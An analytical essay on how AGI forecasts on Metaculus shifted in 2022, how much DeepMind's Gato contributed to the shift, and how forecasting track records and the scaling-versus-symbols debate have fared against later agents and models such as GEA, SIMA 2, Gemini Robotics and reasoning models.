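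None of these forecasters had a record on questions of this kind. Superforecasters and Samotsvety had earned their reputations mainly by forecasting geopolitics and other events a year or less away. In early 2023, the research group Epoch AI combined several AGI forecasts and arrived at a median of 2045. It weighted the forecasts by judgement, giving Samotsvety 0.40, Metaculus 0.23 and the survey of machine-learning researchers 0.08.

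Vasco Grilo collected some Metaculus results on shorter-term AI questions in a comment on Leong's 2023 post. They are given as Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) across questions. Lower is better. The community scored 0.240 six months before the answer was known and 0.254 a year before, about the same as the 0.25 someone would get by always answering 50%. Only 13 questions had been open long enough to count toward the one-year figure, too few to show that the community was bad at forecasting AI, but the scores gave no reason to trust its dates for AGI decades ahead.

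## Whether Gato moved the dates, and whether it should have

Gato can explain only a small part of the shift toward earlier AGI forecasts in 2022. Between October 2021 and 19 June 2022, the median forecast on the weak AGI question moved from 2047 to 2029, about 18 years earlier. The median had already moved about 15 years by 21 April, three weeks before DeepMind announced Gato.

Counting in years slightly understates Gato's possible effect, because a three-year shift matters more when the date is close. The median was about 20 years away in early 2022 and just under ten years away on 21 April, so the remaining time had halved before Gato was released. By 19 June it was six and a half years away, a further cut of about a third, which is still smaller than the earlier one.

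### What the timing allows

Part of the fall came before any of the systems people usually connect with it. By early 2022, the weak question's median had already moved from 2047 to about 2042. DeepMind published Chinchilla at the end of March, PaLM and DALL-E 2 followed in the first week of April, and Flamingo came out on 28 April. On the general AGI question, the median drifted later through most of 2021 and then, judging by eye, began to fall around December. A possible cause is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, because researchers were starting to notice it around then. But the readings are noisy, and some from early 2022 give later dates than those from late 2021. A single steep drop in early 2022, followed by a much flatter stretch, fits them about as well as a decline that began in December.

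The new systems fit the April fall much better, and Leong attributed the first six years of that fall to recent papers. A commenter on the post wondered whether the date had moved later during 2021 because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4, then moved earlier again when people took PaLM as its equivalent. That would explain both the rise and the fall, but the only evidence is the timing.

New forecasters also joined while the date was falling. On 12 April, another commenter noticed that about 60 people had joined the question in the previous few days, nearly all of the 70 newcomers Halperin counted for the whole month. The commenter suspected that hype over the papers, panic on LessWrong and attention from Scott Alexander's blog had drawn them in, but could not tell whether they had thought carefully or followed the crowd.

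The papers could still have caused the fall, because they prompted the posts that brought in the newcomers. But Halperin's question of whether anybody had changed their mind remains open, and only comparing the same people's forecasts before and after the papers could settle it.

Gato can account for at most the three years that the median moved between 21 April and 19 June. The best evidence on timing is a tweet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-risk researcher who founded LessWrong. On 12 May, the day Gato was announced, he wrote scornfully about a large move on Metaculus. The move therefore came before de Freitas's thread of 14 May, and it is unlikely to have been a delayed response to Flamingo, which was by then two weeks old.

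Yudkowsky later described the move as about as large as the five-year fall he had mocked on 18 April, which is harder to reconcile with the other readings. A five-year fall from the April median would have put it in early 2027, but the June reading was January 2029. The median may have risen again by two years, he may have exaggerated, or he may have been looking at the general question. Such a rise would be plausible on a site where about 20 new forecasts can shift the result.

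Most likely, earlier releases and the newcomers they attracted moved the date on the weak question by ten years, and Gato then caused much of a three-year move. Any large effect Gato had on the general question had mostly faded by September, when the median was back within two years of its April date.

### One forecaster's reason

David Johnston, who had a forecast on the weak question, explained his update in a comment under the essay by Jotto999. His main doubt had been whether anybody would try to combine language tasks and game playing in a single system. If researchers didn't find that combination exciting, a system might pass the question's tests long after a focused effort could have built one. Gato combined the two, so he dropped most of this doubt. His forecast had been 2034 when the community's was 2042, and he moved it to 2026 after the news of Gato.

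His reasoning splits the forecast into two parts:

date of announcement = date of ability + delay before someone builds a unified system

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks a determined team could pass all four tests by 2028, but expects that nobody will bother to put the abilities into one system for another six years. The forecast is 2034. Then a leading laboratory presents a unified agent, and the forecaster concludes that there will be no delay. The forecast moves to 2028, although the forecaster's opinion of what AI will be able to do in any given year has not changed.

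This update is correct for a question that requires one system to pass every test. Someone who wants to know when AI will match people at most cognitive tasks learns very little from it, because they cared about the 2028 date all along. A reader who saw only the community median could not tell which part had changed.

Johnston's account is limited evidence. He wrote that he tended to defer somewhat to the community, so some of his eight-year move may reflect the April fall in the community's forecast. He was also one of several hundred forecasters.

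He was also generous to Gato when he wrote that it did "exactly these tasks". Reed and colleagues had shown that one network could chat and play Atari, but it chatted badly, and the weak question requires a system to learn Montezuma's Revenge in less than 100 hours of play. At 60 steps a second, that is fewer than 22 million steps, while the Atari specialists that Gato copied had each trained for 200 million. Gato was good evidence of what laboratories wanted to build, but much weaker evidence that they were close to passing the tests.

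### Whether Gato should have surprised anyone

A forecast should move only on evidence that the forecaster did not fully expect. This follows from a basic rule of probability. Let A be the arrival of AGI by 2035, and G the appearance in 2022 of an agent like Gato. Then

P(A) = P(G) · P(A | G) + P(not G) · P(A | not G)

where P(A | G) is the probability of A once G has happened. Suppose somebody gives A a 40% chance and is 95% sure of G. Even if AGI by 2035 were impossible without G, P(A | G) could be no higher than 0.40 / 0.95, or about 42%. Seeing Gato can therefore add at most two percentage points. Somebody who gave G only a 50% chance could go as high as 80%.

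How surprising Gato was limits how far it should move a forecast of AGI, but the size of the change depends on how much more likely Gato was if AGI is near than if it is far off. An unexpected result that is equally likely in both cases should not move the forecast at all.

The LessWrong essay on "subhuman AGI" describes its author's surprise at Gato. Others had written that their models predicted something like it, but the author's model, "insofar as I had one", had not. The author was scared and shortened their timelines. That was a reasonable response for someone who had only just begun to think about the subject, and it shows that the size of an update may be weak evidence of how important the news was.

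Kokotajlo thought the alarm was overdue. He compared those who were only now alarmed to people who should have worried about COVID early on but began only when hospitals in their own country filled up. Nothing in the paper particularly surprised Sourbut either. In *Gato's Generalisation* he dated Gato's ingredients, tracing learning by imitation to about the early 1990s and attention mechanisms and reusable representations to about the early 2010s. He also noted that researchers had long known fine-tuning to be faster than learning from scratch. Still, he expected any later work that made real progress towards general agents to cite Gato, whether or not Gato had contributed to it.

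One LessWrong commenter wrote down some expectations before reading the detailed results, which is a better test of surprise than recalling it afterwards. The commenter would have been quite surprised if Gato did better at language than a pretrained language model of the same size, and a little surprised if it beat a specialised network of the same size trained on the same amount of robot data. The paper gave the commenter little reason to change their views. Gato's dialogue was poor, and networks trained on one domain did better in the tests on Atari and simulated stacking.

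None of this fully answers Johnston. Kokotajlo wrote that Metaculus "really should have updated earlier", because Gato only combined components that researchers had published over the previous few years. This is a good argument about what was technically possible, but Johnston had doubted that anyone would combine the components, not the components themselves. If anything, the years in which nobody did so were a reason for his doubt. The regular on EleutherAI's server who called the result three years overdue had given the same reason, though presumably not to support Johnston.

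Forecasters who shared Johnston's doubt were therefore justified in making a sizeable update on the weak question. A sizeable update about AGI is much harder to justify, at least for anyone who had followed the field. Such a person could reasonably have had short timelines already, as Kokotajlo did.

### The quarrel over track records

Yudkowsky's complaint was about more than Gato. In the tweet of 18 April, he described spending his life watching other people "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". A good reasoner's forecasts should change in unpredictable directions, because anyone who expects to be more confident next month already has a reason to be more confident now.

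The rule holds exactly for probabilities but only roughly for median dates. If someone gives AGI the same chance of arriving in every future year, their median is always the same number of years away, so it predictably moves a year later with each year that passes without AGI. But Yudkowsky was complaining about dates that kept getting earlier.

Zack M. Davis read the tweets sympathetically. In his reading, Yudkowsky had concluded in 2016, when AlphaGo beat a champion Go player, that deep learning worked, while the forecasters on Metaculus reached the same conclusion only after DALL-E 2, PaLM and Gato came out six years later.

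Jotto999, who had made predictions on more than a thousand Metaculus questions, thought Yudkowsky was taking credit he had not earned. In the essay, Jotto999 compared him to a financial pundit who always warns that a recession may be coming, declines to say when, and reminds everyone of the warning after each fall in the market. To count as a track record, forecasts must be on record beforehand, be clear enough that people can agree on the outcome, include numerical probabilities, and be numerous enough to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had not published a probability distribution for AGI. He had written only that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050". He said he avoided naming years because he feared his numbers would be worse than his intuitions and that timelines were bad for mental health. Jotto999 replied that a forecaster who is very uncertain can submit a wide distribution.

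Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he had made a successful prediction. His April tweet had asked what Metaculus would be forecasting in three years, which implied that the date would move again, and it did within a month. Eli Tyre pointed out that if the date hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he had only asked a question, and most people would have forgotten the tweet.

A commenter called artifex made the more damaging point that the prediction was too easy. The general question's median moved so much that artifex gave an 80% chance that it would fall by another five years at some point in the next three. It later fell by more than five years, from July 2043 to March 2038, but predicting a move of that size on such a volatile question takes almost no skill.

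Kokotajlo objected that Yudkowsky had never claimed a great forecasting record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Yudkowsky had made few forecasts that could be scored. A public register of bets listed two losses for him and no wins. He and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had also gone on record with different odds that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16% and Christiano 8%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so Yudkowsky was closer, though both had thought it unlikely. Christiano had warned in 2022 that the result would be mostly noise.

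Jotto999 had the better argument about credit, but that does not mean the Metaculus date was any good. Yudkowsky might have been right that the date was too late even though he had no track record to prove it, and the people who set it had no track record on AGI either. Kokotajlo took a position between the two. He thought his own AGI forecasts were better than the typical one on Metaculus, but that people who did not know the field could reasonably defer to the site.

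### How accurate Metaculus has been about AI

Metaculus analysed all its resolved AI questions after critics suggested that its AI forecasts were little better than chance. Of these, 64 were yes-or-no questions and 88 were about quantities or dates. On the yes-or-no questions, the community forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. A version weighted towards forecasters with good records scored 0.182.

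The community's score is better than it looks, because even a perfect forecaster would be uncertain about some events. If a forecaster gives events a 30% chance and they happen 30% of the time, the average score is 0.21. In a simulation from the analysis that treated the community's probabilities as exactly right, the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The results are therefore compatible with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to establish it.

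For quantities and dates, the analysis used the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

The range of possible answers is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. F(x) is the probability the forecast gives to answers at or below x, y is the true answer, and the bracket is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The score is the average Brier score over all questions of the form "will the answer be at most x?", and lower is again better. The community scored 0.096, while a forecast that spread the probability evenly over the whole range would have scored 0.172.

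That is clearly better than an even spread, but an even spread is a low standard, since almost anyone who knows the subject can rule out part of the range. One of the analysts added in the comments that the community had been overconfident on the worst of these AI questions, which is a reason not to take a median AGI date at face value.

The scoring method also makes the results less relevant to AGI. It averages a question's forecasts over the whole time it was open, including the last weeks, when the answer may be nearly obvious. This helps explain why the overall score was 0.207, while the score a full year ahead, on the 13 questions Grilo had found, was no better than chance. The 64 questions also covered laboratory funding, new laws and the popularity of research fields, and Metaculus cautioned that a good record across them does not guarantee accuracy on any particular question. The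 analysis could include only resolved questions, which leaves out both AGI questions and favours short-term ones.

Extrapolating from the movement of the forecast dates has worked no better than trusting the dates themselves. After the general question's median fell steeply in 2022 and early 2023, a straight line drawn through its medians showed the forecast date meeting the current date in October 2025. A steeper line, drawn through only the readings since the start of 2022, showed them meeting on 31 October 2023. Both dates passed with the question still open.

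## Why language models and not multi-task agents carried the frontier

DeepMind does not appear to have published a scaled-up Gato, although Demis Hassabis called Gato "just the beginning" in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview released on 1 July 2022 and said that DeepMind was in the middle of scaling it up massively. He gave no size or date. When Fridman suggested that general intelligence would have its greatest effect on the world through language, Hassabis agreed, though he thought a test of AI should also cover actions and creativity.

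The closest thing to a successor was RoboCat, a 2023 DeepMind agent that used Gato's design to control robot arms. Unlike Gato, it did not play games or hold conversations. In December 2024, *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, by researchers at Apple and Georgia Tech, compared a new agent with Gato using Gato's 2022 scores. A year later, *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), from a Google DeepMind group that trains agents to play 3D video games, listed earlier generalist agents and cited only the original Gato.

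It is unclear what happened to the larger version. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and the combined lab concentrated on Gemini, a family of models for text, images and other media. By February 2024, Demis Hassabis was discussing on the Dwarkesh Podcast how to add planning and training like AlphaZero's to language models.

### Why text was easier to scale

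Reed and colleagues anticipated the main difficulty. They wrote that text and images were fairly easy to collect from the web, but that no dataset of that size existed for control. They hoped to find more data in recordings of online games and human drivers, and in videos from YouTube and Twitch. Those videos show what happened in a game but not which buttons the player pressed. A trained agent in a simulator could also produce as much data as anyone wanted. They concluded that getting suitable data was a research question of its own.

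Gato's training data was already limited for some tasks. About 70% of its control tokens came from randomised versions of simulated-body tasks, which the team cut to 6% of the training mix. The real robot contributed 15,700 episodes of 20 seconds each, or about 87 hours of block stacking. The main set of Atari games held only 1.26 billion tokens but made up 9.5% of training, or about 50 billion tokens. Gato must therefore have gone through the same recordings about 40 times. With PaLM's budget and the same mix, a larger Gato would have gone through them more than 200 times. GPT-3, by contrast, got through less than half of its largest collection of web text.

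A million more web pages would cover many new subjects, but new kinds of control data cost money. The SIMA Team had to license commercial games and pay people to play them. In one setup, one person watched the screen and gave instructions that another carried out, so each instruction came before the actions it described.

Controlling a robot also limits the size of a network, because each command must be ready quickly. Gato had a twentieth of a second for each one, whereas people in conversation will wait several seconds for a good answer. Later teams worked around this limit without removing it. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a DeepMind system that produces several actions at a time, using a large network in a data centre and a small decoder on the robot's own computer. Suppose each batch covered half a second. The large network would then have to run only twice a second instead of 20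 times. The SIMA Team still chose Flash-Lite, a small and fast version of Gemini, for its game-playing agent. In some demonstrations, the team also ran the larger Gemini Pro at a slower pace to work out what the agent should do next.

Gato's window of 1,024 tokens was a much tighter limit for actions than for text. The window could hold about 750 words, enough for a short conversation. Each moment of an Atari game took 22 tokens (20 for the frame, one for a separator and one for the button press), so the window held 46 moments, or about three seconds at the usual 15 decisions a second. The block-stacking robot had two cameras, and at full resolution their 128-by-128-pixel images would together take 128 tokens per moment, so 0.4 seconds of images alone would fill the window.

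Language models soon had much longer context windows, but this did not immediately give agents a long memory, because processing many images takes a lot of computation. The Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA), from Apple and Georgia Tech, normally received only its last three observations, at 196 tokens per image. It reached its destination in 62.5% of navigation tests, compared with 72% for a specialist that had additional sensor data. The team suspected that the short memory was partly to blame.

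Text's most important advantage may be that it can describe a task. Gato usually needed a successful demonstration to identify what it should do, so somebody or something had to be able to do the task already. A language model can follow a written request, including one that nobody has made before. Its output is also useful in software, since computer code, search queries and commands are all text, so a laboratory doesn't have to invent an action format or train a specialist agent for each program.

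On a test of operating Android apps, GPT-4o, a general model OpenAI released in 2024, came fairly close to GEA, even though only GEA had trained on recordings of people using such apps. GPT-4o chose the right next action 45% of the time, with the help of a program that labelled the buttons on the screen, and GEA scored 57.3%. Neither figure is good, because a task takes several steps. At 57.3% per step, an agent would get five steps in a row right only about 6% of the time if its errors were independent.

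Language models had no such head start in 3D games. The SIMA Team gave ordinary Gemini models the same kind of screen images and instructions as its own agent and put considerable effort into the prompts, but Flash-Lite succeeded in only 3.2% of tasks and Pro in 7.0%. Broad knowledge from text and pictures was evidently not enough to navigate a 3D world with a keyboard and mouse.

Language models also had customers. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gave companies a product to sell and a reason to pay for larger models, while DeepMind did not offer Gato to any users.

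### Control added to a language model

Gato was a control agent with some text in its training. Later teams instead began with a model that had already learned from huge amounts of text and images, then taught it to act.

GEA is a good example because the team tested what each part contributed. It started from LLaVA-OneVision, an openly available 7-billion-parameter model that takes text and images and produces text. GEA expresses simple actions, such as "pick apple", in words. For motor commands, the team replaced 1,024 of the least used tokens in the model's vocabulary with new ones. Gato used a separate token for each joint, but GEA represents a whole command with two tokens, one for an approximate movement and one to correct the remaining error.

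The team then fine-tuned the model on 2.2 million successful episodes of robot control, games, navigation and phone use, compared with Gato's 63 million training episodes. In a second stage, GEA practised in simulators for 100 million steps and learned from rewards, which Gato never did. Its success rate rose from 60.5% to 82.5% at picking up objects in unfamiliar simulated houses, and from 15.5% to 50% at planning household tasks. This stage needed PopArt, the reward-balancing technique that Gato had not needed.

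To find out how much the pretraining mattered, the researchers trained smaller versions, with about half a billion parameters, on about a third of the data and without the second stage. Some kept only the pretrained language part of the original model, others kept only the part that processes images, and both started the rest from random weights.

| Version | Picking up objects | Following instructions with a robot arm | Procgen arcade games | Phone apps | BabyAI |
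|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and vision pretrained | 57.0 | 48.0 | 24.5 | 50.5 | 84.7 |
| Only vision pretrained | 34.5 | 13.0 | 24.5 | 28.3 | 70.6 |
| Only language pretrained | 9.5 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 26.4 | 49.4 |
| Neither pretrained | 9.0 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 14.1 | 44.4 |
| Both pretrained, control data from one domain | 54.5 | 35.5 | 23.7 | 48.9 | 82.1 |

The figures are success rates in percent, except for the arcade games, which show the percentage of an expert's score, and the phone apps, which show the percentage of correct steps. The version with no pretraining, which is the closest to Gato's method, did far worse than the fully pretrained version on every test. Pretraining on images helped more than pretraining on language. In the arcade games, adding language pretraining to image pretraining didn't help. With the robot arm, neither helped much without the other, and for phone apps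 the two contributed about equally.

GEA's comparison with Gato is less impressive than it sounds. GEA scored 94.7% on Meta-World's simulated robot arm, against Gato's 87.0%, although it used only camera images. In BabyAI, it scored 91.1% to Gato's 93.2%, with about one-ninetieth as many recorded episodes. This is strong evidence that pretraining reduces the amount of control data an agent needs.

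*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* reports that GEA narrowly beat Gato on Atari, 32.7 to 31, but the two numbers are on different scales. GEA's is a percentage of the average human score, while Gato's average of 30.9% is relative to its specialists' scores. Gato at least matched the average human in 23 of 51 games and more than doubled the human score in 11 of them, so its average on the human scale should be about 65% or higher. GEA started from a model of language and images, but it scored zero in 23 of the 44 games it played, including 14 in which Gato had matched or beaten the average human.

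SIMA 2, DeepMind's game-playing agent of 2025, goes further in making actions part of language. It writes actions as ordinary text in a fixed format, without special action tokens, and a simple program converts the text into key presses and mouse movements. The SIMA Team trained it on human play in ten environments, mixed with some of Gemini's original training data. Recordings of play contain no reasoning or conversation, so the team had Gemini Pro add both to a small set of examples. The team then trained SIMA 2 with reinforcement learning. It succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1, which had learned language only from labelled gameplay, and came close to human players in the environments it had trained on. It remained weaker at combat and gathering resources.

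It also followed instructions that were not in its game training. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it identified the red one. It followed instructions in French and Mandarin, though its game data was in English, and interpreted an axe emoji next to a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree.

### What the later agents showed about transfer

In 2022 Kokotajlo and others replied to Gato's critics that transfer between tasks would appear in larger networks. GEA provides a partial test of this claim. The small version trained on all domains beat versions trained on a single domain in all five tests in the table, but most of the gains were small. When the team repeated the training with three random seeds, scores typically varied by one to three points. The gain of 12.5 points with the robot arm is clearly larger than that, but the gains of 0.8 points in arcade games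 and 2.5 in picking up objects could be chance.

The researchers also trained the small agent on every pair of the five domains. Some of the other data greatly improved its performance with the robot arm and on the arcade games, but its performance on picking up objects and BabyAI often got worse. Reinforcement learning also had uneven effects. After the full-size agent trained this way in three other domains, its Atari average fell from 40.3% to 32.7%, though its average across everything outside those three hardly changed.

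Larger versions of GEA performed better, as larger versions of Gato had. But the team compared broad training with single-domain training only at half a billion parameters, smaller than Gato, and did not measure whether the advantage of broad training grows with size. Kokotajlo's prediction therefore remains untested in the form that would have settled the 2022 dispute.

The SIMA Team ran a harder test on two games that were absent from the agent's game training. They were ASKA, a Viking survival game that first became available in 2024, and Minecraft, which people have written about so much that Gemini already contained a lot of information about it. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in both. In Minecraft, it completed at least some attempts in 26 of 50 kinds of task, while SIMA 1 did so in only two, collecting dirt and fighting spiders.

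People who had never played these games also found them hard, succeeding on their first attempts at a selection of the tasks about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. The team warned against reading much into comparisons with the agent, because people tended to fail by running out of time, while the agent failed by exploring poorly. People also learned a game's rules within two or three tasks, so the researchers could count only their first attempts.

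This is much better evidence of transfer than anything in the Gato paper, where the agent had to be fine-tuned before it could do a new task. It is weaker evidence about the effect of size, because SIMA 2 differed from SIMA 1 in its base model, its data and its use of reinforcement learning, and the team did not separate their effects. Much of the benefit probably came from what Gemini had learned from the web. If so, the transfer was more from text and images to action than from one control task to another. The Gato results partly fit this pattern, because earlier training on text and images had helped in the one withheld task with natural-looking pictures.

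Transfer in the opposite direction, from games to other tasks, was negative. After its game training, SIMA 2 scored lower than the original Flash-Lite, by a relative 8% on a coding test, 15% on competition mathematics and 20% on graduate-level science questions. The SIMA Team considered these losses modest, which is fair for an agent built to play games. But the results give a laboratory that mainly wants a better model for mathematics or code no reason to train it on games.

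ASKA also gave the team a way to produce training data without human players. Gemini proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and Gemini watched the recordings and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trained on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, it improved over several rounds until it scored above 50, the threshold for success, on all of them, and on some it did better than the human players used for comparison. Greene had objected in 2022 that an AGI must be able to obtain its own data, and Reed and colleagues had named data as an open problem. This method is a plausible answer to both for video games. It is harder with robots, which cannot run thousands of attempts in parallel and can break things.

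### Robots in 2026

DeepMind's 2026 robot models continue along the same path. Gemini Robotics 2, announced on 30 July in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), controls a humanoid robot from its feet to its fingertips. *Le nouveau modèle IA « Gemini Robotics 2 » de Google DeepMind* reports that it can adapt to a new machine in a few hours. By comparison, Gato controlled one kind of real robot arm. *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) noted that dexterity still lagged.

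Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presented the next version on 10 November as DeepMind's most capable model of this type. Dexterity was a main aim, and DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 tasks. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported the results in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Compared with an earlier model, the success rate rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. On a Mercedes-Benz production line, the model succeeded 96% of the time.

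Gato stacked blocks about half the time, so this is a large advance in four years. Progress is still uneven, since a robot that fails to sweep up rubbish in almost half its attempts is not ready for housework. One internet user commented after DeepMind's announcement that the remaining 4% failure rate is what matters on an assembly line.

### Whether Gato had the right format

Gato looks better in hindsight than its lack of direct successors suggests. The SIMA Team describes its agent much as Reed and colleagues described Gato, with vision, language and action in "a single stream of tokens". Like Gato, GEA learns from recordings by predicting the actions in them, and its loss excludes the images. On this view, DeepMind had the right format in 2022 but trained Gato on the wrong data.

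The GEA experiments support this directly. The first four versions in the table had the same architecture, format and control data, and differed only in what they had learned beforehand. That difference raised the BabyAI score from 44.4% to 84.7%.

Reed and colleagues had already proposed that future work combine the text abilities of models like PaLM with an agent that acts in real time. They expected language to provide a common basis for tasks and bodies that otherwise had nothing in common. They also cited a study from early 2022 in which adding a pretrained language model to a control network improved the network's performance on new tasks, including some in BabyAI. PaLM itself, however, was more than 400 times the size of Gato and far too slow to control the robot.

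Later teams changed Gato's format and kept only the general idea of treating everything as a sequence, which Gato had taken from language models. GEA replaced Gato's 1,024 equal bins with a learned code because earlier work had found that such codes performed better. SIMA 2 writes its actions as text. *Gemini Robotics* has a separate decoder for movement, so its actions do not all come from one network as Gato's did.

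The order of training changed too. Gato learned from all its data at once, while its successors learned from the web first and then from control data. The SIMA Team found it crucial to keep some of the original data in the second stage so that the model could still reason and converse. Nobody seems to have published a comparison with an equally large model trained on everything from the start. A much larger Gato trained mostly on text might have done just as well, but it would have been hard to tell apart from a language model.

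## How the 2022 claims have fared

De Freitas's thread never named Gato, so the fate of Gato's design does not settle whether he was right about scale. Language models are a better test, and the verdict depends on what "scale" means. People in 2022 used the same slogans for three different predictions:

- A bigger network, trained on more data in the same way as GPT-3 or Gato, will become AGI.
- Existing general methods will produce AGI if they get enough computation, whether developers spend it on size, on reinforcement learning or on letting a model reason for longer before it answers.
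- Neural networks will reach AGI without any built-in machinery for manipulating symbols.

### Bigger models of the same kind

Enlarging the network and its training text worked very well up to GPT-4, released in March 2023, and less well after that. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025. In the results OpenAI published with the release, it solved 36.7% of the problems in AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. GPT-4o solved 9.3%, so extra size was still helping. But o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained to work through a problem at length before answering, solved 87.3%.

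Training text was also running short. In December 2024 Sutskever, whom de Freitas had called "right" in 2022, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that this kind of training would end because there is only one internet. A year later he said in an interview that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

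Nobody can strictly refute the prediction, because no laboratory kept building larger copies of GPT-3. But the laboratories stopped treating size as sufficient, and the leading models of 2026 depend heavily on other kinds of training, so Marcus was right about this version of the claim.

### More computation of any kind

R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025, shows most clearly what the laboratories did instead. DeepSeek took a finished language model and gave it problems with answers that a program could check. The model wrote a batch of attempts at each problem. In simplified form, a right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, and training then made the tokens of each attempt more or less likely according to

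Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole batch. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves.

The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with the same number of parameters. Its written reasoning also grew much longer during training, though no one told it to write more. More computation improved the results, both during training and when the model answered questions. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* calls the arrival of such reasoning models "an inflection point".

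A 2026 result shows how much an AI's performance can depend on memory. ARC-AGI-3 requires an AI to explore unfamiliar game-like environments and work out the rules and the goal without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

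De Freitas's list fits this version of the claim much better than the first. Only "bigger" refers to network size. "On/offline" covers learning by acting, the laboratories' main addition. "INNOVATIVE DATA" fairly describes solutions that a model writes and a program checks. "Faster at sampling" matters more when a model writes thousands of words before it answers, and "smarter memory" accounts for the gap between Astra's two scores. There has been less progress on "safer". Marcus (2026) noted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that Astra appeared harder to monitor than earlier systems, though easier to align.

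De Freitas's list did not include having models reason at length before answering, and S4, the one remedy he named, did not replace the transformer. The list ended with an ellipsis, so he could have added almost anything to it later.

Whether reasoning models count as a new fundamental idea is still debatable. Their ingredients existed when de Freitas wrote. Reinforcement learning had produced most of the specialists that Gato copied, and researchers had published chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave a 40% chance that AGI would need no further paradigm shift, by which he meant that AGI would differ from the AI of 2022 by not much more than that AI differed from the AI of 2015. This rough standard allows a change about as large as the transformer, which dates from 2017, and reasoning models are well within it.

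Others use "scaling" more narrowly. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay by a Google DeepMind scientist, lists four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling models and data, paradigm shifts, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself. Much of what de Freitas called scaling could go under one of the other three.

The broad version of the scaling claim has done very well as an account of how AI would progress after 2022. Whether it is right about AGI remains open, because progress so far does not guarantee that the same methods will cover whatever is still missing.

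### Networks without built-in symbols

De Freitas wrote that "big nets have no issue creating [symbols] and manipulating them". Marcus estimated an 80% chance that symbol manipulation would be part of the solution. Both can now cite the same evidence in support of their views.

While solving ARC-AGI-3, Astra wrote itself compact notes in its own notation. In one environment it recorded the current level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms, then worked out which control performed which operation. Marcus found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product "explicitly creates and manipulate symbolic world models". His description closely resembles de Freitas's tweet. If the network learned to write such notes during training, the result supports de Freitas, as well as Browning and LeCun, who had argued that a network can learn to manipulate symbols. If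 OpenAI's engineers designed special machinery for it, the result supports Marcus. OpenAI has not explained how the system works, as Marcus complained in the same post.

Marcus has a better argument in mathematics. The AI proofs of 2026 rely on Lean, a programming language in which a conventional program, written by people, checks every step of a proof. A neural network with a proof checker is a hybrid in the ordinary sense of the word. But the checker does not find the proof, and it is an external tool for the network, as it is for a mathematician who uses Lean. The record suggests that a network can do without built-in symbolic machinery if it has access to symbolic tools, which is close to what de Freitas meant by "Symbols are tools in the world".

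Evidence cannot settle some of the disagreement. Marcus said in 2022 that a network that learned to manipulate symbols would still be a hybrid. On that definition, a network would confirm his view whether it succeeded or failed at symbolic reasoning.

### Cubes, gloves and electricity

Marcus's best-known example from May 2022 was DALL-E 2's failure to draw "a red cube on top of a blue cube". Alexander bet a reader $100 that image models would overcome the same weakness on harder scenes. To win, he needed a model to draw at least three of five scenes correctly by June 2025, with ten attempts at each. One scene was a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth.

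After three months, Alexander declared that he had won the bet, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. His readers disagreed, as did a team of professional data labellers, and he went back to waiting. In July 2025 he announced that he had won after all, because GPT-4o had drawn all five scenes. The error that Marcus had treated as a sign of deep incomprehension had lasted about three years. GPT-4o produces images by a different method from DALL-E 2's, and OpenAI had suspected from the start that DALL-E 2's design was at fault, so Alexander's win does not show that scale removed the error.

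In the autumn of 2022, Marcus described three ways scaling might fail. The world might not contain enough data, it might not have enough computing power, or some important tasks might not improve with scale.

The warning about data was the best of the three. He cited a mathematical argument by William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen that language models of the time might need an infeasible amount of text to learn what sentences mean, though he thought its assumptions too strong to take it "as gospel". Models have since become far better at using language than that argument would suggest. But the supply of good text did become a limit, which is one reason the laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and model-generated data.

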